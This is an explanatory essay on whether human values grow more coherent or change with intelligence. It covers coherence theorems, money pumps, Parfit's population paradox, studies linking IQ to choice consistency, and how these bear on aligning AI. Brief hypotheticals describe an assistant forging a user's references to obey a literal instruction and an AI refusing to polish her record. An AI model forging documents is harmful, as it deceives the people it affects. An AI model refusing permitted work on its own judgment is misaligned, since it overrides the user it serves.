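# Do Human Values Scale with Intelligence? What the Answer Means for Aligning Humanity with AI

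## The question and what "scale" can mean

Human values are the things people treat as worth having, doing or protecting, such as honesty, friendship, security and success. Most people hold many values and find that they conflict. What happens to values as intelligence grows is an old kind of philosophical question. It has become a practical one because some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to build machines far more intelligent than any person and have them act on human values. *Do Our Values Scale With Intelligence?*, an essay on the blog of the technology company HTEC, asks whether people would hold the same values if they had been far more intelligent.

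For example, Dana, a technician in a hospital laboratory, wants to be honest, to be loyal to Tom, who trained her, and to become head of the laboratory. These aims usually don't conflict. Then, in the same month that the hospital starts looking for a new laboratory head, Tom mislabels some samples and hides it. Dana would rather tell the hospital than cover for Tom, because patients are at risk. She would rather cover for Tom than get the job at his expense. And she would rather get the job by slightly embellishing her record than be fully honest about herself. Each choice looks reasonable to her on its own, but together they form a cycle in which she prefers honesty to loyalty, loyalty to promotion, and promotion to honesty.

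Now suppose Dana becomes much more intelligent. She can foresee the consequences of anything she says, learn any skill for the job in a week, and persuade almost anyone of almost anything. She can pursue all three aims much further than before. Whether her values "scale" depends on what we mean by "values" and "scale".

### Value, wellbeing and intelligence

Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as standards, so they apply more widely than a passing wish. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey (2023), can matter at work, in sport and in politics, and among family as much as among strangers. This is why the improved account of her record bothers Dana at all. Her conflict is also ordinary. The model in *Schwartz Value Theory* arranges ten types of value in a circle, and one of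 its two main conflicts sets power and achievement against benevolence, which is roughly Dana's conflict between the promotion and Tom.

Philosophers often use "values" differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) treats values as, roughly, facts about what is good or bad. He notes that philosophers dispute whether such facts exist, and that in practice an AI system could only follow somebody's beliefs about them. The psychological sense leaves that dispute open. It also suits this question better, because a belief about what is worth having can change as its holder learns more, while a fact about what is good presumably would not.

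Wellbeing is a separate concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as how well a person's life is going for that person, and sorts theories into three families: those that identify it with pleasure, those that identify it with getting what one desires, and those that list goods, such as friendship, that improve a life. Dana may value honesty and have a worse life because of it. She may also get the job and be miserable in it. Gabriel adds that people want things that harm them, and that someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want very little. Giving people what they value therefore may not do them good.

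The usual starting point for defining intelligence is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condensed several dozen existing definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus, though others remain in use. The definition doesn't specify the goals, so Dana becomes more intelligent when she gets better at achieving hers in many kinds of situations, whether or not she also becomes kinder or wiser. This is an advantage because a definition that included good values would settle whether values scale with intelligence before anyone had looked at the evidence.

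### Where a value shows

Stated values are the ones a person reports when asked, and Dana says she puts honesty first. Revealed values are the ones an observer infers from her choices, which show that she puts promotion ahead of honesty whenever the untruth is small. Reflective values are the ones she would endorse after weighing the trade-offs with some care, and they may differ from what she said. Dana might decide that the small untruths were a mistake, or she might admit that her talk about honesty was partly for show.

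Each kind of evidence has its own problem. Gabriel notes a known difficulty with choices, which is that many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. A month of Dana's conduct could fit a woman who loves honesty and fears conflict, or one who cares only for her reputation. Choices also give reliable information only about situations that people actually meet, so they are a poor guide to emergencies. With statements and reflection, people may have nothing definite to report. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on earlier research to argue that people rarely have a ready-made preference in a new setting; they form one by reflecting, which turns a latent value into a concrete choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) makes the related point that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons. A preference is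 then evidence of a value and can stand in for it, with some loss.

Much technical work skips the distinction. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers that aimed to align AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what values are, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is the least reliable, because the researchers who classified the papers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static or changing, compared with about 86% on the use of preferences and 75% on whether a paper gave a definition. Still, a method that takes today's preferences as its fixed target does not address what those preferences would become.

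### Three questions in one

**Does more intelligence make values more coherent?** Values are coherent when the rankings they produce contain no contradictions, and Dana's circle is a contradiction. A more intelligent Dana would presumably notice it. What she would do next is less clear, because she can break the circle at any of its three links:

| The choice she reverses | Her new order | What she does |
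|---|---|---|
| Promotion over honesty | Honesty, loyalty, promotion | Reports Tom and gives a true account of herself |
| Honesty over loyalty | Loyalty, promotion, honesty | Covers for Tom |
| Loyalty over promotion | Promotion, honesty, loyalty | Goes for the job, at Tom's expense if necessary |

All three orders are coherent, so the demand for coherence gives her a reason to give up her circular preferences but doesn't help her choose among the three.

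**Does more intelligence change what a person values?** With more intelligence, Dana might stop caring about the post, or her loyalty might spread from Tom to the patients whose samples he mislabelled. Evidence on this is easy to misread, because people can change their choices without changing their values. If Dana comes to see that covering for Tom will let him make a worse mistake and end his career, she may report him out of the same loyalty that made her want to protect him.

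The best-known claim in this area is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent wants for its own sake. Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, objects that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports separating intelligence from goals in this way. She argues that intelligence in people is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a social setting, and she expects that a generally intelligent machine would also have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations are possible, while Mitchell's evidence comes from the minds that psychologists have been able to study. Some combination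 of great intelligence and strange goals could be possible even if no human ever has it. Mitchell's point therefore carries more weight for Dana than for a machine that engineers build by quite different means, where it is harder to know how far the human evidence applies.

**Do values still guide their holder when knowledge and power grow?** Dana learned honesty in a life where lying meant saying something false. She can now choose true statements that will lead the hospital board to believe whatever suits her. She never had to decide whether that is honest, because she couldn't do it before. She may be as committed to honesty as ever and still not know the answer.

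In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer takes this to an extreme with a thought experiment in which ants direct humans using the ants' own concepts. In his first scenario, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, tasks that ants can grasp. When a disease arrives, the humans carry on with these tasks while the colonies collapse, because nothing in their instructions led them to study disease. The guidance fails even though no one's values have changed. Conitzer worries that human concepts may prove just as narrow for directing a superintelligent AI, which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly characterise in *From AGI to ASI* as a system more capable than large organisations of people. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, for example because ants did not create humans.

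The answers can differ for a single person. Dana might come to rank honesty first, then loyalty, then promotion. She would then be coherent and have kept her values, but she still wouldn't know what to think about true sentences that mislead. Or she might come to care only about the promotion. She would then be coherent and always know what to do, but her values would have changed, and few people would call that moral progress. She might also keep her circular preferences and use her new foresight to prevent choices involving Tom, the job and the truth from arising close together. Her intelligence would then make the contradiction easier to live with, so she would have less reason to remove it.

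The second and third questions are not perfectly distinct. Suppose Dana decides that misleading people with true sentences is dishonest after all. She may have applied her old value to a new case or adopted a slightly different value under the same name, and there may be no fact that settles which she did.

### Language models and alignment

The evidence on these questions comes from people and from language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how an unfinished piece of text will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes layers of simple connected units and a training procedure that adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Developers then refine the model, often by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the ones they don't. This method lets human preferences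 shape the model directly, in addition to whatever it picked up from human writing.

Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they generate intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer badly. A reasoning system checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and finds that the coffee beans fit best. The extra steps take more computation and are sometimes irrelevant or repetitive. Researchers studying values can use this mode to compare the same system with little deliberation and with a lot, which is hard to do with human subjects.

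The gap between stated and revealed values also appears in these systems. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the priorities two models stated when asked directly with the priorities implied by their choices in a set of dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first in their choices. Across all the values, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Newer models have since replaced both, so these numbers illustrate the distinction but don't measure current systems. The results still make it unwise to rely on a questionnaire alone to learn a model's values.

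Aligning AI with people means making AI systems act according to what people want or value. Gabriel divides the task into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow some set of values, and a normative part, which values those should be. He also separates several possible targets, and Dana's case shows how much they differ. Suppose she tells an AI assistant to get her the job. An assistant that follows instructions literally might forge her references. One that follows her intentions wouldn't, because she didn't mean that. One that follows her revealed preferences would touch up her record, as she does herself. One that serves her informed preferences would do what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. One that serves her wellbeing might advise her to stay where she is, and one that follows moral values would have to consider the patients.

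In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Price and Vold want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", which requires more than copying how people now behave. If human values change with greater intelligence, an AI that adopts people's current values will act differently from one that develops them further. The first would polish Dana's record, while the second might refuse because a more thoughtful Dana would have given up the habit.

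The reverse idea, aligning humanity with AI, means changing people's skills, institutions or values so that they and AI systems fit together. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025) proposes a version that runs in both directions, with AI adapting to human values while people learn to engage critically with AI and evolve alongside it. The paper sets an agenda for a workshop, so it offers a direction more than a result. Dana could learn to check what her assistant writes, or the hospital could change how it appoints people. Dana could also stop caring about whatever the assistant handles badly, which would also be a kind of fit but a much less welcome change.

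Another alternative is to rely on many systems instead of a single superior mind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first emerge as a patchwork of limited systems with complementary skills, much as firms and markets do things that none of their members could do alone. Genewein and colleagues likewise list large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes to superintelligence. Both works describe how great capability might arise. Whether people would live better with such an arrangement is a separate question, and the answer depends on orchestration, which means setting the rules, roles and channels through which the systems interact. In Dana's hospital, one simple program could check every label against the patient's record, and another could send errors to somebody with no stake in the appointment. Neither task would involve weighing loyalty, and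 Dana might never face her choice. But whoever wrote the programs' rules would still have had to decide how much a mislabelled sample matters against a colleague's career.

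## What makes a set of values coherent

Dana's circular preferences break a rule that decision theorists call transitivity. If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, transitivity requires her to like X at least as much as Z. A separate rule, completeness, requires her to have a view on every pair, so she must like X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, she is indifferent between them.

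If someone's preferences over a finite list of options obey both rules, she can give each option a number so that a preferred option always has the higher one. These numbers form a utility function. For example, she can score each option by counting the options on the list that she likes no better than it. If she prefers X to Y, X scores higher because its count includes everything in Y's count plus X itself. No such numbers exist for Dana's circle. Honesty would need a higher number than loyalty, loyalty a higher one than promotion, and promotion a higher one than honesty, so honesty's number would have to be higher than itself.

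These numbers give only the order of an agent's preferences, which isn't enough for choices that involve risk. The standard result for risky choices is the Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out in full. The theorem adds two rules. Independence means that if Dana prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that might give her X to the same gamble with Y in X's place. Continuity means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some gamble between X and Z to getting Y for certain, and prefers getting Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) if and only if its preferences obey all four rules.

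### The money pump

Breaking a theorem's rules isn't obviously a fault, so people usually use a money pump to show that it is. Suppose Dana can pay colleagues to swap shifts, and she prefers the early shift to the late shift, the late shift to the night shift, and the night shift to the early shift. She starts with the night shift and pays £1 to swap it for the late shift, £1 to swap that for the early shift, and £1 to swap that for the night shift. She is back on the night shift with £3 less, and given her preferences, she would pay to make the same swaps again.

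Dana has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another plan was better by her own standards in some respect and worse in none. She could have kept the night shift and the £3. Her loss doesn't depend on deception, since Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires that the person in such a case know in advance what decision problem they face. Such a loss can also happen without anyone exploiting the person. In an example from Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk, someone would rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose, and so spends a lot of time in taxis.

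A real person would presumably stop after a round or two. But to stop, Dana has to refuse a swap she claims to want, and then she is no longer acting on the three preferences she started with.

### Why intelligence might push towards coherence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this point about rationality to machines, arguing that AI systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In the talk version, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program whose owner also wants it to play checkers. Each time the program acts, it has to choose which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one goal against the other.

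With its premises separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's choices don't fit the maximising of expected utility, then in some situations it will follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently intelligent agent's choices will fit the maximising of expected utility.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that incoherent choices lead to waste. His main example is Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved thirty. To avoid this waste,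 he has to accept options below some price per life and refuse those above it. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, as long as his choices fit one. The rule becomes inexact when some options are large compared with his budget.

The argument has no bearing on what Robert should care about. Yudkowsky points out that Robert could value a ten-year-old's life five times as much as a seventy-year-old's and still be consistent. So even if the argument succeeds, Dana still has the same three orders to choose from.

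An agent that is open to exploitation also won't necessarily change to prevent it. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines *The Basic AI Drives*, objects that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. An agent that is seldom in a position to be exploited loses little by staying as it is. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, but adds that humans may be unable to see whatever incoherence remains in a very powerful machine. The argument alone can't show how far intelligent people and capable AI systems have fewer contradictions in their values, but researchers can measure this.

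### Gaps are different from circles

Thornley reviews the results that writers on AI cite for the first premise and finds that none of them establishes it. Dominated strategies don't appear in the Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but that theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

His argument depends on completeness. A person can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. He imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make you prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't. They have what he calls a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means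 a preference.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps as well. You have the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album in exchange, and you accept, since you don't prefer what you have. They then offer you the egg without the dollar, and you accept again, since you don't prefer the album. You now have only the egg, when you could have kept the dollar too.

However, your preferences didn't require you to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you have given up the egg with the dollar, you refuse the egg without it and keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you had none between the album and the egg alone. He proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided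 that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent can look ahead and avoid any situation where every available option is worse than something it has turned down.

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, suggested trading only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. This prevents the loss just described but causes another, as a note to the LessWrong copy of Thornley's post explains. Suppose you have only the egg and can swap it for the album, then the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule, you refuse the first swap, so you never get the dollar.

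Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump in which a person with gaps in their preferences seems compelled to lose. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from there. Thornley answers that an agent which remembers what it turned down doesn't choose in that way, and he sees no reason to expect advanced AI to forget. Gustafsson may still be right that a rational agent ought to ignore the past. But Omohundro's prediction depends on intelligent agents actually ignoring it, and remembering takes them very little effort.

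Critics replied in the comments on the same copy. One objected to the title, arguing that theorems about coherence plainly exist, even if none has exactly the form Thornley attacks. Thornley accepts that some theorems are relevant to coherence and denies only that they support the first premise. The same critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter sketched a plausible example, a system that leaves some pairs unranked because it has worked out that ranking every possible trade would take too much computation.

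A further reply is that the remembering agent becomes complete in practice. Once you have swapped the egg and a dollar for the album, you treat the album as better than the egg alone, so to an observer you seem to have preferred it all along. This is fair as a description of behaviour, but the apparent preference depends on the order in which the offers arrived. If you had started with the album and a dollar, you would have ended up treating the egg as better than the album alone. In both cases you avoid waste without judging whether the egg or the album is worth more.

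The case against circles is therefore much stronger than the case against gaps. It is also a little narrower than the case for transitivity, because someone may prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. Those preferences violate transitivity without forming a circle.

### Whether any behaviour could be incoherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. Any sequence of actions perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to performing exactly that sequence and 0 to anything else. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that favours twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states the conclusion that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah was objecting to the inference, which many people make, that an agent that fits a utility function also pursues goals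 in the world, and so might seek power and resources.

The objection also applies to Dana. If she values the experience of swapping shifts, then she is paying £3 a round for it and has lost nothing. She could defend her original circle in a similar way. Telling the hospital about Tom's samples protects patients, while telling it about the small embellishments in her record protects nobody in particular. If she put honesty above loyalty to protect patients, then "honesty" meant two different things in her rankings, and they never formed a circle. This gives her a way out besides the three reversals.

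If every difference between situations can matter, nobody is ever incoherent and the concept is useless. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Risk to patients passes this test, but the mere fact that a shift came from a swap probably doesn't. Applying the test requires judging what is worth caring about, so an observer can't use logic alone to establish that Dana's values are coherent.

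Few of the replies to Shah dispute his construction. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is pressure toward such behavior, though no logical guarantee of it. Training could supply some of this pressure. When developers reward an AI system for its results, strategies that go in circles tend to score badly, so a preference for going in circles has little chance to develop. Shah accepts that people may build goal-directed systems for reasons like this, but argues that these reasons come from how people build machines and not from intelligence alone.

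### Conflict without contradiction

Dana's honesty and loyalty conflicted only when Tom's mistake left her with no option that served both. Values conflict when circumstances prevent someone from satisfying them all. They contradict each other when they produce rankings that can't all be true, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. More intelligence can reduce conflict by helping someone find new options. It could help Dana find a way to protect the patients and spare Tom without changing what she values.

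The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that some conflict between values would always remain. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that people have many genuine ends, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy, that can't all be fully realised together, and that there is no master value to measure them by. Choosing between them therefore means losing something of real worth. Philosophers call this view value pluralism. Such conflict doesn't imply an error in reasoning, and a pluralist need not have any circular preferences.

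Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, drew a stronger conclusion. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that some valuable options are incomparable: neither is better, and they aren't equally good. The sign of this, as with Thornley's egg and album, is that improving one option slightly doesn't make it better than the other. Raz also held that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. In his view, someone who would name a price for giving up a friend hasn't understood friendship. But refusing to compare can do harm. Robert's dilemma comes from an experiment published in 2000, and Yudkowsky reports that most participants got angry with Robert just for considering whether the transplant was worth the money, although the money could have saved other lives. Chang thinks that such options are often comparable, but that they stand in a fourth relation, parity, in addition to better,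 worse and equal.

Whether more intelligence would close the gap depends on its cause. If Dana can't choose between two careers because she knows too little about them, more knowledge should close it. If Raz or Chang is right about her case, the gap would remain even if she were perfectly informed. She can't use the dollar test to distinguish the two cases, because a small bonus also leaves a person undecided when they simply lack knowledge.

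A set of values can also be coherent as a group. By this standard, a person does well if she picks an option and no other option would serve one of her values better without serving another worse. Economists call such an option Pareto-optimal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice fails this standard. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, then trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, 1 orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, so she is worse off however she values apples relative to oranges.

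This standard doesn't require a fixed exchange rate between values. Suppose Dana scores reporting Tom 10 for honesty and 0 for loyalty, covering for him 0 and 10, and giving him a week to report himself 4 and 4. Giving him a week passes because neither alternative does better on one value without doing worse on the other. But no fixed weighting of the two values would select it, because if the weights add up to 1, one of the extremes always scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. The other two options pass as well, so the standard helps Dana avoid pointless losses but leaves her with the same hard choice. It also applies to only one choice at a time. Over a series of choices, she needs something like Thornley's policy too. Without it, she could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone.

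### The mere addition paradox

Each way of repairing Dana's circle is tolerable. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit found a conflict for which no repair seems tolerable. It concerns how to compare populations of different sizes. In the version below, welfare is a number for how well a life goes. A life at 100 is excellent, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
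|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 100, and 10 others at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | The same 20 people as in A+, all at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

In A+, the original ten people are as well off as they are in A, and ten more people have lives that are well worth living. It is hard to see how adding them could make things worse. B has the same twenty people as A+, but their total and average welfare are higher and nobody is worse off than anyone else, so B seems better than A+. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity B is better than A.

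Some people can accept that, but the same steps apply to B. Adding 20 people at 40 and then levelling everyone to 64 produces a population of 40 with a higher total welfare than before. Each round doubles the population and multiplies each person's welfare by 0.8. After twenty rounds there are about 10.5 million people with a welfare of about 1.15 each, in lives barely worth living, and the reasoning implies that this is better than ten people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Most people want to say that A is better, and then their judgements form a circle like Dana's.

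Every way of resolving the contradiction has a drawback. Ranking populations by total welfare means accepting the conclusion. Ranking them by average welfare blocks the first step, since A+ has a lower average than A, but it leads to a worse result elsewhere. Adding one person in agony at −100 to population A gives an average of about 82, while adding the ten people at 50 gives 75, so adding the person in agony ranks higher. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, has argued that "better than" may not be transitive. That removes the contradiction by allowing a circular ranking, but the money pump is a reason not to allow one.

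Gaps help only in part. If A and A+ are incomparable, it no longer follows that B is better than A, and Parfit explored a solution of this kind in his later work. But A can't be better than B either. If it were, then since B is better than A+, A would be better than A+, which contradicts their being incomparable. The same reasoning works for the vast population if all the new people arrive at once. Suppose we add 100,000 people at 1 to population A, then level everyone to 1.1, a step that raises both the total and the average. Someone who accepts these two steps may deny that the result is better than A, but can't maintain that A is better, which was the judgement they wanted to protect.

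It would be natural to hope that a cleverer theory could avoid all of this. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that limit the hope. Each takes a short list of conditions that look very hard to deny and shows that no ranking of populations satisfies them all. Roughly stated, a version from 2011 has these five:

- If two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
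- A slight gain for one person doesn't justify reducing any number of people from excellent lives to barely tolerable ones.
- A slight loss for one of the best-off people can be worth it if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- Some number of people with bad lives is so bad to add that adding any number of people with lives worth living would be at least as good.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain very bad lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

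The theorem's conditions don't include Parfit's first step, that adding people with good lives can't make things worse, so rejecting that step doesn't avoid the theorem. The theorem assumes that a ranking is transitive but not that it is complete, so some pairs of populations can be left unranked. Someone who believes in widespread incomparability could still weaken "at least as good" to "not worse" in the conditions.

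It takes careful thought to find this conflict and a proof to show that rewording can't remove it, so a more intelligent reasoner would presumably find it sooner, along with others like it. But the proof shows only that at least one condition must be given up. People have to decide which to give up by how plausible each one seems, and the conditions were included because they all seem very plausible. Two people could reason without a mistake, give up different conditions, and both end up coherent.

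Further thought could still help by undermining one of the judgements. Some philosophers argue that people can't imagine millions of lives and so shouldn't trust their reaction to the repugnant conclusion. A 2021 statement in the journal *Utilitas*, signed by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, said that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion. This was some progress after almost forty years of work, but the signatories didn't agree on which theory to accept.

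## Whether more intelligent people have more coherent values

We might expect more intelligent people to have more coherent values, because contradictions are harmful and intelligent people are better able to notice them. Economists have found that people who do well on reasoning tests contradict themselves somewhat less when dividing money. Philosophers and psychologists have found little sign of the same advantage in how people judge moral dilemmas. Political scientists have studied how people's opinions on policy fit together, but this evidence is harder to interpret because opinions can fit together for reasons unrelated to logic.

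### Choices about money

The best-known study of choices is *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between a blue account and a red one. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance. The exchange rate changed between rounds, so giving up one red point might add two blue points in one round and half a blue point in another. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid a euro for every four points in that round's paying account.

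Suppose Dana takes part. In one round she can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or a mixture, giving up two blue points for each red one. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In a later round the exchange rate is reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In the earlier round she could have had 50 blue and 25 red, which is more of both than her later choice, so that round implies that she prefers 20 blue and 40 red to 40 blue and 20 red. In the later round she could have had 25 blue and 50 red, which is more of both than her earlier choice, so that round implies the opposite. If she prefers more points to fewer, no utility function fits both choices.

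The score measures how serious such contradictions are. In each round, the mixture Dana chose in the other round would have cost her 80% of her budget. If we count an option as rejected only when it cost less than 80%, the contradiction disappears, so her score is 0.8. Someone whose choices contain no contradictions scores 1.

The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in the choices of 22.8% of the real participants, while every simulated participant had at least one. Participants with little education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with a lot, and older participants scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

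There is less evidence about ability itself. In the same panel, 467 people also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10.) Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.193 between scores on this test and consistency scores, which means the test accounts for only about 4% of the variation in consistency.

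The correlation is weak partly because the consistency score is unreliable, which hides some of any real relationship. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked whether people who score high on one set of choices also score high on another. They put the reliability for the Dutch data at 0.503, where 1 would be perfect agreement, mainly because people's scores differ so little that small accidents can change their order. Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, cite a reliability of about 0.8 for the reflection test. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.193 by the square root of 0.503 × 0.8 corrects for the noise in both tests and gives about 0.3. Even then, the reflection test would account for less than a tenth of the variation in consistency.

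Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, found a similar result with a simpler task. They gave 1,066 trainee truck drivers at one American company lists of choices between the same lottery and a guaranteed payment that rose down the list. A consistent driver might switch from the lottery to the payment once it was large enough, but would not switch back, because that would mean turning down more money than they had just accepted. Drivers in the top quarter on an IQ test were about 25% more likely to be consistent than those in the bottom quarter. On similar lists of choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, the difference was about 15%. According to Choi and colleagues, the correlation between IQ and consistency among the truckers was about 0.22, close to the correlation in their own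 study.

Willadsen and colleagues found the same kind of link in Denmark, among 686 schoolchildren and more than 2,200 adults aged 18 to 80. Scores on pattern puzzles and reflection questions both predicted who would switch back and forth. So the link is probably real but small, and it isn't limited to truckers or to one test.

It also may not be a link with people's values. Perhaps abler people want things in a more orderly way, or perhaps everyone's wants are about equally orderly and abler people make fewer slips when they act on them. The research on risk favours slips. Burks and colleagues found that drivers with higher IQs were more willing to take calculated risks, which looks like a difference in what they wanted. But Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, pooled 62 results from 30 studies and found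 no credible link between ability and dislike of risk. They trace the apparent links to the design of the tests. Take a test with ten choices, in seven of which the risky option is worth more on average. Someone who is indifferent to risk will pick the safe option three times. Someone who clicks at random will pick it about five times and look cautious. On a test with the proportions reversed, the same random clicking would look reckless. (Burks and colleagues also found abler drivers more patient, and the pooled results don't bear on that.)

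If ability mostly reduces slips, it may not make Dana's preferences much more coherent. She would give the same circular answers if someone asked her again, so they weren't slips.

People can also get a perfect score without thinking much about their choices. Someone who puts every point in the blue account in every round never contradicts themselves, although in many rounds they are buying the more expensive points for no reason. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who almost always put everything in one account. They also point out that people may follow a simple rule because a problem is too complex for them. Their choices will then be consistent but won't necessarily show what they want. A more thoughtful participant who considers each round on its merits has more chances to contradict themselves.

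Consistency in one setting also doesn't carry over reliably to others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared people's supermarket purchases with their choices in experiments and found no correlation between consistency in the supermarket and consistency in risky choices. Consistency was moderately correlated across different experimental tasks. They suggest that consistency is several skills rather than one. If so, someone who is more consistent than most people about lotteries may not be more consistent about groceries, and there is even less reason to expect them to be more consistent about friendship or honesty.

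### Intelligence, schooling and attention

People with high test scores also tend to have more schooling and more money, and either could explain the link between IQ and consistency. Burks and colleagues still found the link after adjusting for schooling, household income, age, race, gender and personality. This makes it unlikely that schooling or income fully explains the link, though such adjustments are reliable only if the researchers measured the right things well.

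Schooling seems to have an effect of its own. In *The Role of Education Interventions in Improving Economic Rationality* (2018), Kim, Choi and colleagues followed up a programme in Malawi that randomly offered some girls in secondary school a year of financial support. Four years later, the girls offered support made more consistent choices than the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for changes in cognitive skills. Because the offers were random, this is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations with IQ. The result suggests that people can learn to be more consistent without becoming more intelligent.

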